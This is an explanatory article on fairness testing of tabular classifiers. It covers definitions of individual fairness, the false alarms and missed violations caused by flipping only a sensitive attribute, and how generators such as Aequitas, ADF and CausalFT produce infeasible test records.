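# Generating Realistic Test Inputs for Fairness Testing

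## Individual fairness testing and what makes a test input realistic

Fairness testing is the branch of software testing that looks for unjustified differences in how a program treats people. The program is usually a classifier, which learns from past examples to sort new records into classes. A bank's classifier might use an applicant's age, sex, race, income, savings and employment status to decide whether to give or refuse a loan. Features such as sex, race and age are called sensitive attributes, and they should not by themselves change a decision. In *Fairness Testing*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 100 papers and found that 89 dealt with sex or gender, 57 with race and 41 with age. They define a fairness bug as any flaw that makes a system depart from the fairness conditions it ought to meet, and fairness testing as running the code to expose such flaws.

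Fairness conditions fall into two families. Group fairness compares rates, such as the shares of men and women who get loans, while individual fairness compares one person with another. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) shows why comparing rates is not enough, using an imaginary loan program that approves a random 30% of applicants of one race and the 30% with the most savings from the other. The approval rates are equal, but the program applies a different rule to each race.

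Testers of individual fairness therefore hunt for single cases, which they call discriminatory instances. Write f for the classifier and x for a record. Then x is a discriminatory instance if some other record x′ exists such that

f(x) ≠ f(x′), where x and x′ differ in at least one sensitive attribute and agree on every non-sensitive attribute.

Du and Chen (2025) give an example in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*. A model uses age, relationship, class of work and occupation to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with numbers standing for the categories. It predicts no for the record (23, 1, 3, 7) and yes for (33, 1, 3, 7). Only the age has changed, so the 23-year-old's record is a discriminatory instance. The record a tester starts from is the base instance, the altered record is its counterpart, and changing only the sensitive attribute is a plain flip.

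A reader may fairly object that 33-year-olds do tend to earn more than 23-year-olds, and the definition does not resolve this. Galhotra and colleagues write that discrimination in their sense is not necessarily bad. The test shows that the attribute alone changed the output, and people then have to judge whether it should have.

### Three definitions of individual fairness

Individual fairness requires treating similar people alike, but this leaves open who counts as similar. The literature has three main answers, and one example can illustrate them all. In *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025), a model assigns a 27-year-old applicant with an income of 65,000 a 60% probability of receiving a loan. The fairness question is whether the probability would have been the same if this applicant had been a woman.

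Fairness through awareness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. It starts from a measure d of how far apart two people are for the task at hand, here their creditworthiness. If M(x) is the distribution of outcomes that the classifier gives to person x, and D measures the distance between two such distributions, then for every pair of people

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

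For a yes-or-no decision, one standard choice of D is the difference between the two approval probabilities. A woman at distance 0.05 from the 27-year-old man must then have an approval probability between 55% and 65%. But somebody has to supply d. Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to such a measure one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and they imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it.

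Causal fairness, which Galhotra and colleagues introduced, needs no such measure. The tester changes "man" to "woman", keeps the age of 27, the income of 65,000 and every other entry, and runs the program again. If the decision changes, the program has violated causal fairness. "Causal" here refers only to the effect of changing an input on the program's output, not to any effect of sex in the outside world.

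Those outside causes are the concern of counterfactual fairness, the proposal of Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Here the comparison is with the person as she would have been. If sex affects occupation, hours and pay, then the female version of the applicant might earn 58,000 instead of 65,000, and the tester has to change that entry too. Formally, for a person with sensitive attribute A = a and other features X = x, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

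P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every value a′ that the attribute can take. U stands for unobserved background factors that none of the observed features cause. The subscript A←a′ means "set A to a′ and let everything downstream of A adjust". Working out that adjustment takes a causal model, which is a strong thing to assume.

A model can satisfy causal fairness but not counterfactual fairness, or the reverse, as an example from Kusner and colleagues shows. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a simple numerical version, let A be 1 for that race and 0 for others, U be aggressiveness, X = A + U be the preference for red, and the accident rate be U. An insurer that predicts accidents from X alone passes every plain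 flip, because its model does not use A. But it is not counterfactually fair, because it overcharges members of that race, whose X would be 1 lower if they belonged to another. An insurer that predicts X − A recovers U exactly and is counterfactually fair, but it fails the plain flip, because changing A while holding X fixed changes the prediction.

Chen and colleagues treat fairness through awareness as the most general of these ideas. The inequality gives causal fairness if d is zero for any two records that differ only in a sensitive attribute, and counterfactual fairness if d is zero for a person and that person's counterfactual self.

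Most generators, the programs that produce test inputs, check causal fairness. Of the 18 papers on search-based generation that Chen and colleagues tabulate, 15 use it and only one uses counterfactual fairness. Causal fairness is popular mainly because it is convenient to test. Software testers normally need an oracle, a way of knowing the right answer for each input, and nobody knows the right answer for an invented loan applicant. Flipping only the sensitive attribute avoids this problem, because the tester just checks whether the two outputs agree. Themis, the tool that Galhotra and colleagues built, therefore needs little more than the program and a schema, a list of the features and the values each may take. It draws a record uniformly at random, tries the other values of the sensitive attribute, records whether the output ever changes, and repeats. If p is the share of draws that show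 discrimination and r is the number of draws so far, the margin of error is z√(p(1 − p)/r), where z depends on the chosen confidence level. When p is one tenth, a margin of two percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 865 draws.

In *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners on AI projects at one South American software company and concluded that practitioners find fairness definitions hard to interpret and apply. An automatic flip is attractive in that setting, despite its faults.

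### Why testers generate inputs

An alternative is to test on real records. This works well enough for group fairness, since any dataset that includes both men and women allows a comparison of rates. But testing individual fairness requires two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, and Chen and colleagues observe that such pairs are not easy to find.

The public datasets on which researchers try out their methods are also small beside the range of inputs a model accepts. Four of them recur throughout the literature:

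- Adult comes from the March 1994 US Current Population Survey, according to *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021), and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- German Credit holds 1,000 records of people who applied for credit at a German bank, which *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, describes as covering their finances, credit history and demographics, and the task is to rate each as a good or bad risk.
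- Bank Marketing records a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, and the task is to predict which clients will subscribe to a term deposit.
- COMPAS covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial tool scored in 2013 and 2014, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years.

Du and Chen compare the number of available records with the number of possible ones. Their most extreme case is KDD, another common dataset, whose 19 features allow about 4.13 × 10^15 combinations of values.

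| Dataset | Available records | Possible combinations | Combinations per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 1.45 × 10^8 | about 23,500 |
| Adult | 45,222 | 4.81 × 10^9 | about 106,000 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 8.85 × 10^9 | 8.85 million |
| KDD | 284,556 | 4.13 × 10^15 | about 14.5 billion |

A model could treat everyone in its dataset fairly and still discriminate against a new applicant. However, these totals overstate the problem, because they appear to let each feature vary independently, and many of the resulting combinations could not describe a real applicant.

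Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Galhotra and colleagues warn that restricting the inputs to real-world ones can hide discrimination, and they compute their main score over the full input domain. They accept that a bank may care only about applications like those of its own customers, and they call the result on such a subset "apparent discrimination". Using a subset can also create a disparity. If older customers have higher incomes and savings, a program that uses only income and savings will approve more of them even though it ignores age. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, argue instead that discriminatory instances far from the real data are unlikely to occur in practice and so may not reveal how fair a model is.

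An impossible applicant can show how a program uses an attribute, which a developer may want to know. But a count of such cases is a poor estimate of harm, because nobody is harmed by a decision about a person who cannot exist. Testers don't have to limit themselves to the records they already have, though, because an input that is absent from the dataset can still be useful if a real person could supply it.

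### Four ways to be unrealistic

The simplest fault in a test input is an out-of-range value. The standard example, from Chen and colleagues, is a loan to a ten-year-old. They trace it to generators that alter features without an explicit limit on the size of the change and count any input as a success if flipping the protected attribute changes the outcome. Ten is a valid human age, so a tester needs to know something about lending to catch the error.

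In a contradictory combination, each value is acceptable alone but conflicts with another. The Adult dataset has a column for sex and one for relationship, whose values include "Husband" and "Wife". *FairLay-ML* (2024), which presents a tool for debugging fairness, notes that changing "Male" to "Female" without also changing "Husband" to "Wife" can distort the result of a test. Other combinations are harder to judge. Some participants in that work remarked that a separated person may still be somebody's husband or wife, so a rule against combining "separated" with either value would have excluded real people.

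Other combinations are possible but very rare. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a paper on credit decisions, gives the example of changing an applicant's race while keeping the zip code. If few or no people of the second race live in that area, the altered record describes someone who is rare or absent in the population, although no rule excludes such a person. Testers should be slower to reject an input for being rare than for being contradictory. Du and Chen do not assume any constraint that involves a sensitive attribute, because the constraint could itself be unfair. They mention very talented students who, in some countries, graduate from university very young. A filter that removed every rare combination would leave those graduates untested.

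The last fault is in the set of records as a whole. Suppose a generator returns 1,000 loan applicants, all believable, but 900 are widows in their seventies. Checking the records one by one would reveal nothing wrong, yet the set is useless for estimating how often the bank's real applicants would face discrimination. Xiao and colleagues define naturalness for the whole set, as how closely its value distributions and correlations match those of the population. In practice, the original dataset stands in for the population, so any skew in how it was collected carries over into the standard.

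These faults are problems of either feasibility or naturalness. A record is feasible if every value is allowed and no two values contradict each other, which excludes the ten-year-old borrower and the female "Husband". The rare applicant and the lopsided set of a thousand records are problems of naturalness, which, unlike feasibility, is a matter of degree.

### The pair can fail on either side

A fairness test consists of two records, and either or both can be unrealistic. The Adult dataset lists a married man as "Husband", so changing only the sex in his real record produces an unrealistic female "Husband". If a generator that draws values at random produces the female "Husband" first, the base instance is infeasible and changing the sex corrects it. A record of a ten-year-old borrower is impossible both before and after the change.

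Better base instances therefore solve only part of the problem. Xiao and colleagues take great care over the first record of each pair, then make the second by changing the sensitive attribute in the first. *TabChange* (2026), which proposes a method for changing attributes in tabular data, reports the same practice in earlier work on natural test inputs and warns that leaving related attributes unadjusted can undermine the validity of the test. Some testing procedures do adjust them. The one that *Fairness Invariants* (2026) uses for hand-written decision programs flips the sensitive attribute and also updates the features that depend on it, which requires knowing which features those are.

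## Why changing only the sensitive attribute gives implausible pairs

A test case in *FairLay-ML* shows how changing only the sensitive attribute can mislead. The record, in the format of the Adult dataset, describes a Black man who works 80 hours a week as a cleaner and whose relationship entry is "Husband". The model predicts that he earns more than $50,000 a year. If the tester changes only "Male" to "Female", the prediction falls to the lower income band, which makes the record a discriminatory instance under the usual definition. If the tester also changes "Husband" to "Wife", the prediction returns to the higher band.

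| Sex | Relationship | Predicted income |
|---|---|---|
| Male | Husband | above $50,000 |
| Female | Husband | $50,000 or less |
| Female | Wife | above $50,000 |

Only the middle row gets the worse prediction, and only its entries contradict each other. A tester who stops at that row will report discrimination against women, but this is a false alarm, because the third row shows that the model gives a married man and a married woman in the same job the same prediction. Changing only the sensitive attribute can also miss a violation, when the prediction stays the same after that change but differs once the related entries change too.

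### An audit of 100 plain flips

*FairLay-ML* tried to measure both errors through a manual check of how natural its test cases were. The evaluators drew 100 cases at random from those the tool had generated on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute. If flipping sex had made related entries inconsistent, they could adjust those entries and rerun the model. The paper reported a false positive rate of 20.4% and a false negative rate of 27.5%.

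These four figures do not share a denominator. The false positives and true negatives add up to 100%, and so do the false negatives and true positives. So 20.4% is the share of false alarms among the cases where the adjusted pair got the same prediction, and 27.5% is the share of missed violations among the cases where the adjusted pair got different predictions. The paper gives only percentages, but just one set of whole numbers adding up to 100 cases fits them:

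| | Adjusted pair: predictions differ | Adjusted pair: predictions agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flip: predictions differ | 37 | 10 | 47 |
| Plain flip: predictions agree | 14 | 39 | 53 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

To judge how far to trust a result, a tester needs the rows more than the columns. Of the 47 alarms, 10 were false, or about one in five. Of the 53 clean results, 14 were missed violations, or about one in four. The two tests therefore disagree on 24 of the 100 cases. A developer who looked only at the overall rates would miss most of this disagreement, because the plain flip found discrimination in 47 cases and the adjusted test in 51.

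Applying these rates to other systems would be unwise. The audit covers one dataset and one sensitive attribute, and each rate is based on about 50 cases, so the sampling error alone is 11 or 12 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. The cases came from a generator similar to Themis, not directly from the census records, so some may have been implausible before the sensitive attribute was changed. The tool's own developers also made the judgements used as ground truth. Another team might decide, for example, that the cleaner's wife would be unlikely to work 80 hours a week and change that entry too, and each such choice can move a case to a different cell of the table.

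### False alarms

A false alarm occurs when the contradiction in the flipped record changes the model's output. The plot of relationships among women in *FairLay-ML* shows no visible share of husbands, so the model had almost no examples of a female "Husband" to learn from. Its output for such a record is a by-product of how it fitted everyone else.

To see how this can happen, suppose a scoring model gives 2 points for "Male", 3 for "Husband" and 5 for "Wife", and predicts a high income at 5 points or more. The married man has 2 + 3 = 5 points and the married woman has 5, so both get the high prediction. The female "Husband" loses the 2 points for "Male" but doesn't gain the 2 extra points for being a "Wife", so she has 3 points and gets the low prediction. The model represents being a married man in two columns, and the plain flip changes only one of them. The published case gives the real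 model's predictions but not its inner workings, so this explanation of what happened to the cleaner is likely but not proven.

False alarms could be especially harmful when testers look for the largest differences. *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far a plain flip can move the predicted probability of a good outcome in the worst case. For a neural network on Adult, flipping sex produced a gap between women and men of 0.05 on average and 0.21 in the extremes. In the worst cases, women could gain 0.24 in predicted probability from being changed to men, while men could gain only 0.03 from being changed to women.

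All the base instances behind those two figures were real census records, about 10,200 women and 20,100 men, but flipping sex still turns every wife into a man recorded as "Wife". If this contradiction affects the network's output, these pairs will be concentrated among the largest differences. Monjezi and colleagues fit their worst-case estimate to the 50 largest differences in each group, so a few dozen contradictory records could decide the result. Anyone relying on such a figure should first check how many of those 50 women are wives.

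### Missed violations

Changing only the sensitive attribute misses violations in which the model disadvantages a group through features correlated with that attribute, because those features stay the same.

The extreme case is a model that never receives the sensitive attribute, such as the insurer's model that predicts accidents only from a preference for red cars. It passes every test that changes only that attribute, however it uses the other features.

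Models that do not take the sensitive attribute as an input are common because the rules often forbid using it, as Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) point out in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*. In their example, a bank decides on loans from annual salary and account balance alone, and refuses a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. Changing only her sex does not change the decision, because the bank's rule does not use it. But in the example's causal model, sex affects both salary and balance, and as a man the same applicant would have had 50,796 and 13,852. If the bank's rule accepts those figures, then she was refused because of the effect of her sex on her finances.

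In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in models they had trained without the sensitive attribute, on Adult, German Credit and a crime dataset. They took people a model had rejected and searched for small changes to their other features that would get them approved. Then they gave the changed profiles to a second classifier, trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the same features. In their example, a young researcher called Anna gets a loan only after changes to her contract length, income and regular transactions, and the second classifier classifies the new profile as a man's.

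They conclude that models trained without sensitive attributes often remain biased. Their method shows that the changes that lead to approval also tend to make a profile look more male, which is a good reason to investigate. This does not show that the features involved are unfair to use, since a longer employment contract might be more typical of men and also make repayment more likely.

Changing only the sensitive attribute can also miss correlated features when it is used to create training data. In *Prediction Sensitivity*, Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022) needed a fair model to evaluate their detector of unfair predictions. They copied every training record, flipped the sensitive attribute in the copy and kept the outcome the same. On the Adult dataset, this trains a model to treat sex alone as irrelevant to income, but each woman's male copy still has her job category. They warn that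 the resulting model may still discriminate through such features. Their detector did worse on real data than on synthetic data, and they suggest that either these missed correlations or milder bias in the real data could explain the difference.

### When a plain flip is harmless

Changing only the sensitive attribute gives the right fairness verdict when no other feature depends on it, or when the features that do depend on it have too little weight in the model to change its decision.

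Sensitive attributes differ in how strongly they are linked to other columns. *TabChange* measures these links with mutual information, a score for how much one column reveals about another. In Adult, sex scores 0.27 with relationship and 0.12 with marital status, out of a maximum of 0.69 for a two-valued attribute. In COMPAS, no two features score above 0.05. When the researchers flipped only race, every test record in both datasets still obeyed the rules they had mined from the data, and 99.4% of the COMPAS records still did when they flipped only sex.

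The German Credit results are harder to explain. Sex and age have association scores of at most 0.04 with every other feature, yet only 45% of the test records satisfied the mined rules after sex was flipped, and 43% after age was flipped. One possible reason is that a rule can link sex to a combination of features even when sex is only weakly associated with each one. Another is that the dataset is small, so some of the mined rules may be coincidences that a real applicant could violate.

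The average correlation is an even worse guide, so testers should look at the strongest correlation instead. Suppose a tester finds that the correlations between sex and the 11 other features in that version of Adult average between 0.05 and 0.10. An average that low can still include a strong correlation, since one of 0.60 and ten of 0.03 average 0.08. The ten weak correlations don't make a female "Husband" plausible, because any two conflicting entries make a record contradictory.

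Even the score of 0.27 for sex and relationship is a kind of average over all the values of relationship. "Husband" practically determines a person's sex, while "Unmarried" can apply to either sex. Flipping only sex therefore creates a contradiction for the married cleaner but not for an unmarried clerk in the same dataset.

### The dispute over the right comparison

The audit treats the adjusted pair as the ground truth, but researchers disagree about how much a tester should adjust. Alvarez and Ruggieri classify changing only the sensitive attribute as a *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") comparison, and counterfactual fairness as a *mutatis mutandis* ("changing what needs to be changed") comparison.

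They prefer the second, because they regard attributes such as sex and race as social constructs. Societies have used these categories for generations to sort people and give or deny them opportunities, so a woman's salary may already reflect her sex. If a woman has to make more effort than a man to earn 35,000, she should be compared with a man who made the same effort as she did and earned more, rather than with a man who earns 35,000. They call this principle "fairness given the difference" and credit the phrase to the legal scholar Kohler-Hausmann, who used it in a panel discussion in 2021. It first appeared in print in *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), an earlier paper on the same method.

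One practical reason to keep all else equal is that nobody can dispute what the counterpart looks like. The salary of 50,796, by contrast, comes from a causal model, and Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that no such model has a ground truth behind it. The model describes an agreed view of the problem, which may not be the only view or the correct one. The bank could also argue that it did not create the pay gap, that it applies one rule to everybody, and that salary bears on whether a borrower can repay. Correspondence studies, an established research method, keep all else equal too. Researchers send employers applications that match except for a sign of the applicant's race or sex, to isolate what the employer does.

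Much of this disagreement is about which kind of discrimination the test should detect. Changing only the sensitive attribute tests for direct use of it. Alvarez and Ruggieri are concerned with indirect discrimination under EU law, where an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The decision-maker can be liable even without intending this. A test for indirect discrimination cannot hold salary fixed, because it has to capture the effect of using salary in the decision.

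Their experiments do not settle which comparison is better. The adjusted comparison found more cases of discrimination than the unadjusted one, but this is expected if it gives each woman a better-paid male counterpart.

*FlipTest* (2019), which matches people across groups statistically, gives the example of a simple model that rates people with no prior arrests as low risk, people with two or more as high risk, and people with exactly one as either, with equal probability. Changing only the sensitive attribute would not affect the ratings, apart from this random variation, because the model uses only arrests. But the two groups have different numbers of arrests, and when the matching accounts for this, some pairs get different ratings. In one set of such pairs, every person had more arrests than the matched person in the other group, by 1.44 on average. This may not be discrimination if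 the arrests reflect what people did, but it quite possibly is if they reflect where the police patrol. *FlipTest* accepts that the appropriate test may depend on the setting.

The "Husband" case does not really belong to this dispute, because changing "Husband" to "Wife" involves no estimate of how the cleaner's life would have gone as a woman. Both words record that the person is somebody's spouse, and "Wife" is the dataset's word for a woman. Even a tester who wants all else equal should therefore make the change, since otherwise the counterpart differs in more than sex. Adjusting salary, job category or weekly hours does require estimating the effect of sex, and people can reasonably disagree about how large that effect is and whether it belongs in the test.

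### Whether an impossible pair is still evidence

Changing only the sensitive attribute can be defended in a case like the cleaner's, because even an impossible applicant can show how a program uses an attribute. Two inputs that differed in a single entry got different outputs, so the output depends on that entry.

*Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (Monjezi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) bases a measurement on this idea. Its tool, DICE, holds a person's other features fixed, tries every combination of the sensitive attributes and sorts the model's scores into groups of nearly equal values. If there are k groups, then by one of the paper's two measures the model has used log₂ k bits of protected information about that person. The Adult dataset has 90 possible combinations of sex, race and age, and in an hour's search DICE found records that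 produced about 36 groups. If an application should not use sex, race or age, such a result points to a defect.

However, they concede that unrealistic counterparts can add false positives and so overstate the discrimination. For a record containing "Husband", 45 of the 90 combinations pair that value with "female".

Galhotra and colleagues warn that realistic inputs can hide discrimination, which is also an argument for changing only the sensitive attribute. Maughan and colleagues make the same point about generators of realistic counterparts.

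For the cleaner, the defence is partly correct, since the made-up scoring model does use the entry for sex, adding 2 points for "Male". But the plain flip wrongly suggests that this disadvantages married women, for whom "Wife" makes up the difference. It disadvantages unmarried women. An unmarried man who gets 3 points for his job and hours reaches 5 with the 2 for "Male", while an unmarried woman with the same job and hours stays at 3. This is real discrimination, and a plain flip of an unmarried person's record would find it without creating a contradiction. A tester should therefore treat an impossible pair as a reason to look for the same dependence in records that could exist.

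The search may find nothing, because a more flexible model could change its prediction only when a husband's sex is changed to female. The remaining risk would then be to people whose records contain mistakes. If a clerk entered the wrong sex for a married man, the man's record would describe a female husband and the man would get the lower prediction. The developer should fix this as a fault in how the model handles bad data, since it is not evidence of how the model treats women.

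## How perturbation-based generators produce infeasible inputs

Changing only the sensitive attribute in a real person's record can produce an impossible record. Most generators also generate the base instance, and their search can make it impossible even before they change the sensitive attribute.

*Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2022) describes the framework that most of these generators share. The generator starts from a set of records, called seeds. In the global phase, it moves out from the seeds across the input space, looking for discriminatory instances, which are records whose prediction changes when the sensitive attribute does. In the local phase, it makes small changes to each instance it has found and keeps every new record that is also discriminatory.

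The local phase assumes that the model under test is robust, as Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018) explain for their generator, Aequitas, in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*. Similar inputs usually get similar outputs, so if the model gives different predictions for a man and an otherwise identical woman, it will probably do the same for similar pairs.

Neither phase checks whether a record could describe a real person, so the local phase generates more infeasible records from infeasible seeds. If the seed describes a ten-year-old borrower, a neighbouring record with slightly larger savings also describes a ten-year-old borrower.

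### Where each kind of search loses feasibility

Themis draws a value for every column independently, without separate global and local phases, and Aequitas begins the same way. Uniform drawing gives good coverage. If 1% of the input space is discriminatory, 459 draws have a 99% chance of hitting that part at least once. But the draws don't preserve relations between columns. The Adult dataset has two values for sex, six for relationship and seven for marital status, which makes 84 combinations. In 14 of them, a woman is a "Husband" or a man is a "Wife". In another six, a male "Husband" or female "Wife" is divorced, widowed or has never married. About 24% of uniform draws are therefore contradictory on these three columns alone.

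In its local phase, Aequitas picks one non-sensitive column at a time and adds or subtracts 1. The simplest version picks the column and the direction at random. The most directed version is more likely to pick columns and directions that have already produced discriminatory instances. This feedback doesn't measure realism, so Aequitas changes a column more often if doing so produces discriminatory instances, even when the changes lead away from the real population.

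*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes Symbolic Generation (SG), which uses a decision tree to approximate the model. SG takes the conditions along one input's path through the tree, negates one of them and has a solver find values that satisfy the new list. Suppose the path is "relationship is Husband, marital status is married". Negating the second condition calls for an unmarried husband, and the solver will return one unless it also has a constraint that excludes this combination, because the tree approximates the model's decisions and doesn't describe which combinations occur in the population. AFT, a newer generator, also samples its test cases from the paths of such trees. *Approximation-guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2024) reports that AFT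 beats ExpGA by a factor of 3.42 in efficiency and 1.16 in diversity, but neither figure measures realism.

ExpGA is a genetic algorithm that creates new records from old ones. Crossover joins part of one record to part of another, and mutation changes a value at random. If crossover splits the records of a married man and an unmarried woman just before the column for sex, one of the offspring is a woman whose relationship is "Husband". This combination is impossible, even though each value comes from one of the parent records and both parent records can describe real people.

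ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair use the internal workings of a neural network. A gradient measures how the network's output would respond to a small change in each column. Zhang and colleagues' ADF follows gradients in both phases. EIDIG works similarly but reuses earlier gradients to reduce computation. NeuronFair identifies the neurons most involved in biased outputs and uses them to direct the search. In all three, the direction of each step depends on the network, not on what a real person's record could look like.

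### One record through several steps

Zhang and colleagues follow a record from Adult through ADF, with sex as the sensitive attribute. It starts as

(4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 40, 100).

In the order given by the dataset's documentation, these codes describe a married man in his forties, labeled "Husband", who does craft or repair work for a private employer for 40 hours a week. The final 100 means his native country is missing. This reading is an inference, but it is well supported because Ma and colleagues print a record in the same format, and it decodes to the first person in the Adult file.

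ADF flips the sex to make the counterpart, a female "Husband", and computes the gradients g and g′ at the two records. It then moves every non-sensitive column a for which the two gradients have the same sign:

x ← clip(x + d), where d_a = sign(g_a) if sign(g_a) = sign(g′_a), and 0 otherwise.

A record describing an impossible woman therefore helps direct the search from the first step. The table shows how the record changes. The last column is a hypothetical further step, and the others follow the published example.

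| Column | Start | After the global step | After a local step | After one more step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | private | self-employed | self-employed | self-employed |
| Occupation | craft or repair | other service | other service | other service |
| Marital status | married | married | married | married |
| Relationship | "Husband" | "Own-child" | "Own-child" | "Wife" |
| Sex | male | male | male | male |
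| Weekly hours | 40 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| Native country | missing | country 39 | country 39 | country 39 |

After the global step, flipping the sex changes the prediction, so ADF keeps the record as a discriminatory instance. A one-unit change is small for weekly hours but not for a category code. Subtracting 1 from the relationship code turned a "Husband" into an "Own-child" (a son or daughter of the householder). The record is still possible, since a married man in his forties may live with his parents.

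The local phase changes one column at a time. It picks column a with probability proportional to 1/(|g_a| + |g′_a|), so the columns with the least effect on the output change most often. Here weekly hours has a 61% chance of changing at each step and relationship only 2%. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 local steps per seed, so relationship would still change about 20 times. Each change is equally likely to go up or down, and one step down from "Own-child" makes the man a "Wife".

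Zhang and colleagues use the clip function to "filter out unreal perturbed inputs". It works on each column separately:

clip(x)_a = min(max(x_a, lowest allowed value), highest allowed value).

Clipping repairs range errors. For example, the global step would have lowered marital status from 0 to −1, a meaningless code, and clipping restored it to 0. But clipping leaves every contradiction between allowed values unchanged. It returns a male "Wife" as is, because "male" and "Wife" are both allowed values.

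Clipping can also introduce an error. The code for a missing country, 100, lies outside the allowed range, so the function replaced it with 39, the highest country code, and assigned a specific native country to a man whose origin was unknown. Clipping catches the ten-year-old borrower only if somebody has set the minimum age above ten.

Sex and relationship are strongly linked in the Adult dataset, so checking each column separately can miss infeasible combinations of the two. This link is a clear exception to Zhang and colleagues' description of the features of most tabular data as "relatively independent from each other".

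### What the usual score rewards

Researchers usually rank generators by how many discriminatory instances they find. Ma and colleagues, for example, proposed a better way to choose seeds, and their main result is a rise in the average number found from 1,803 to 3,038. When Zhang and colleagues tested for sex discrimination on Adult, ADF found 47,644 discriminatory instances among 259,227 distinct records, while Aequitas found 2,930 among 32,148.

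ADF found 73,497 discriminatory instances for sex on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 people. Some of these could describe real applicants who are not in the dataset, but the impossible ones count equally toward the score.

Scoring generators by how many distinct discriminatory records they find can favor those that leave the realistic region. Suppose a generator may produce 10,000 records, and flipping the sex changes the prediction for 10% of realistic records and 30% of unrealistic ones. The generator would score 1,000 if all its records were realistic and 3,000 if none were. Even if the two rates were equal, a generator that had used up the realistic cases near a seed could raise its score only by moving further away, because repeated records don't count. Filtering out impossible people would make the generator look worse unless the researchers also reported a score for naturalness.

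Some papers report the share of generated records that are discriminatory, which is easy to misread. Udeshi and colleagues tested a classifier designed to be fair, and 70% of the inputs from the most directed version of Aequitas were discriminatory. When they sampled the whole input space uniformly, they estimated the share at 3.9%. The 70% reflects how well the search finds regions with many discriminatory inputs. The 3.9% gives every input combination equal weight, so the share among real applicants could be higher or lower.

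### CausalFT: varying a second feature

Du and Chen designed CausalFT as an addition to existing generators. They noticed that a sensitive attribute often affects predictions jointly with one other feature, as age does with marital status in the Adult dataset. Ordinary generators perturb that feature the same way as the rest.

CausalFT first fits a causal graph to the training data, using a method called LiNGAM that assumes linear effects. It considers each feature n that the sensitive attribute s affects directly and that lies on a path to the outcome y, and scores it by

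c(s, n) = θ × the average over all α and β of |p(y | do(s = α)) − p(y | do(n = β))|.

Here θ is the estimated strength of the link between s and n, and do(s = α) means setting s to the value α. CausalFT picks the feature with the highest score. For Adult, the chosen feature is *relationship* when the sensitive attribute is sex, *marital status* when it is age, and *native country* when it is race.

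The word "causal" should be read with some caution here. In the graph for Adult, age affects sex through marital status, but marital status doesn't determine anyone's sex. Du and Chen show that the graphs are stable, with an average of 1.6 links differing between graphs from resampled data, but a stable graph can still be wrong. Using the graphs to choose features does seem useful for searching, since it did significantly better than using correlation in 831 of 1,296 comparisons.

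Next, CausalFT temporarily treats the chosen feature as sensitive too. The two records in a pair may differ in the original sensitive feature, the chosen feature, or both, and the base generator perturbs only the remaining columns.

At this stage, a violation is weak evidence of discrimination. If a separated man and a married woman get different predictions, the cause could be sex, marital status or the combination. The relaxed definition even accepts a pair of men who differ only in marital status. The second change also doesn't make the counterpart more realistic. In the cleaner's case, replacing "Husband" with "Wife" kept the person married, whereas CausalFT can give the second feature any allowed value.

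Du and Chen therefore repair such pairs before counting them. For each record in the pair, CausalFT searches the test data for a record that differs only in the sensitive attribute and gets a different prediction. In their example, a separated man and a married woman got different predictions. The search then found a married man who matched the woman in everything but sex and got a different prediction from hers. Because there are only two possible predictions, the two men must have got the same one, so marital status made no difference for the man and the repaired pair isolates the effect of sex.

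The paper reports that about 24% of pairs needed repair and about 81% of those repairs succeeded. But its counts give a somewhat lower share needing repair, between 13% and 23% depending on the dataset, attribute and model.

The main experiment combined 18 pairings of dataset and sensitive attribute with six generators, four models and three scores, for a total of 1,296 cases. The generators were Aequitas's successors SG, ExpGA, ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair, plus BREAM, which works from a copy of the model. CausalFT significantly improved the score in 1,209 cases (93%) and added at most about 270 seconds of running time. One of the largest gains was on Dutch census data with sex as the sensitive attribute, where NeuronFair went from 3,020 to 3,440 discriminatory instances per 10,000 records. There were exceptions, such as sex on Adult, where ExpGA's share fell from 26.7% to 24.9% on one of the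 neural networks.

None of the three scores measures realism. One is the share of discriminatory instances. The other two, which account for 864 of the cases, measure gaps between groups within the generated records. The first of these is the difference in favourable predictions overall, and the second is the same difference among people whose true outcome is favourable. A wider gap between generated men and women is weak evidence about the gap between real men and women. The last score also requires a true outcome, which a generated person does not have.

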